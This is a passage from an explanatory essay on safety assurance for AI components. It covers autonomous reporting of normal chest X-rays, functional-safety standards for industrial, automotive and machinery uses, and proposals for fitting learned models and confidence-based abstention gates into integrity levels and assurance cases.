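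In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) describe a shortage of the radiologists who would read the films the AI does not clear. The United Kingdom has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Removing normal films would free some of radiologists' time but leave them with a higher proportion of difficult cases, which could tire them and shift their sense of what normal looks like. Nash and colleagues suggest mixing some normal films back in. They also want radiologists to read a random sample of the films the AI has cleared, because the usual checks for discrepancies disappear once no radiologist reads those films.

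### What standards and assessors accept

Oxipit, which makes ChestLink, has a European CE mark for autonomous reporting of films with no abnormality. Nash and colleagues explain that British law still prohibits the practice because a human operator must sign each report. Approval therefore depends on who must take responsibility as well as on the miss rate.

For industrial equipment, ISO/IEC's 2024 report notes that mature functional-safety standards don't cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. The report discusses how to detect when a system should switch away from its AI component and how to use diverse components, but as a technical report it imposes no requirements. ISO/IEC is preparing a fuller specification, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples of application, closed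 on 11 April 2026.

For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers the design of thresholds, the use of numerical targets alongside qualitative arguments, and the periodic re-evaluation of both during operation. For machinery, the EU regulation adopted in 2023 to replace the Machinery Directive requires outside assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It isn't obvious that this phrase covers a gate whose model and score stay fixed after training.

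Assessors disagree about how to fit learned components into integrity levels. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020), of Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, acknowledge that IEC 61508 marks AI as not recommended for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. They read this as a warning against systems that reconfigure themselves after a fault, not as a ban on AI in the control system. They propose treating the model's errors as random failures and counting them, along with hardware failures, toward the function's allowed failure rate. If a SIL 2 function may fail on 1% of demands and hardware failures account for 0.2%, the model may account for the remaining 0.8%.

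This proposal suits an abstention gate because the budget requires a measured miss rate. But Braband and Schäbe also want the assessor to check that the model is correct according to accepted scientific theory, and no such theory exists for a large language model's confidence. Demonstrating SIL 4 from a record of use instead would take 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years for a single device.

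Adler and Klaes doubt that learned components can meet level-based targets. They estimate that common classifiers err on between 0.1% and 10% of inputs, while SIL 4 allows failure on at most 0.01% of demands. They recommend an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to evidence and lists every assumption. For a gate, the claim might be that it releases at most 1% of the model's wrong answers about English tenancy contracts. The evidence would include 299 withheld errors from a random sample and the results of the switching tests. The assumptions would be that future contracts resemble the sample, that the graders were right, and that enough reviewers are on duty.

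An auditor can check the grading and the staffing, but it is much harder to establish whether future cases will resemble the sample. The National Academies similarly conclude that error rates for detectors of novel inputs, and of conditions outside a system's intended domain, are valid only if the test examples represent what the system will encounter later, and nobody can check that before deployment. In the same report, they call for learned components to provide calibrated measures of their uncertainty, so they do not reject gates that use such measures. But they find that current components still fall short of safety-critical standards, because these components discount rare events and can't guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions.
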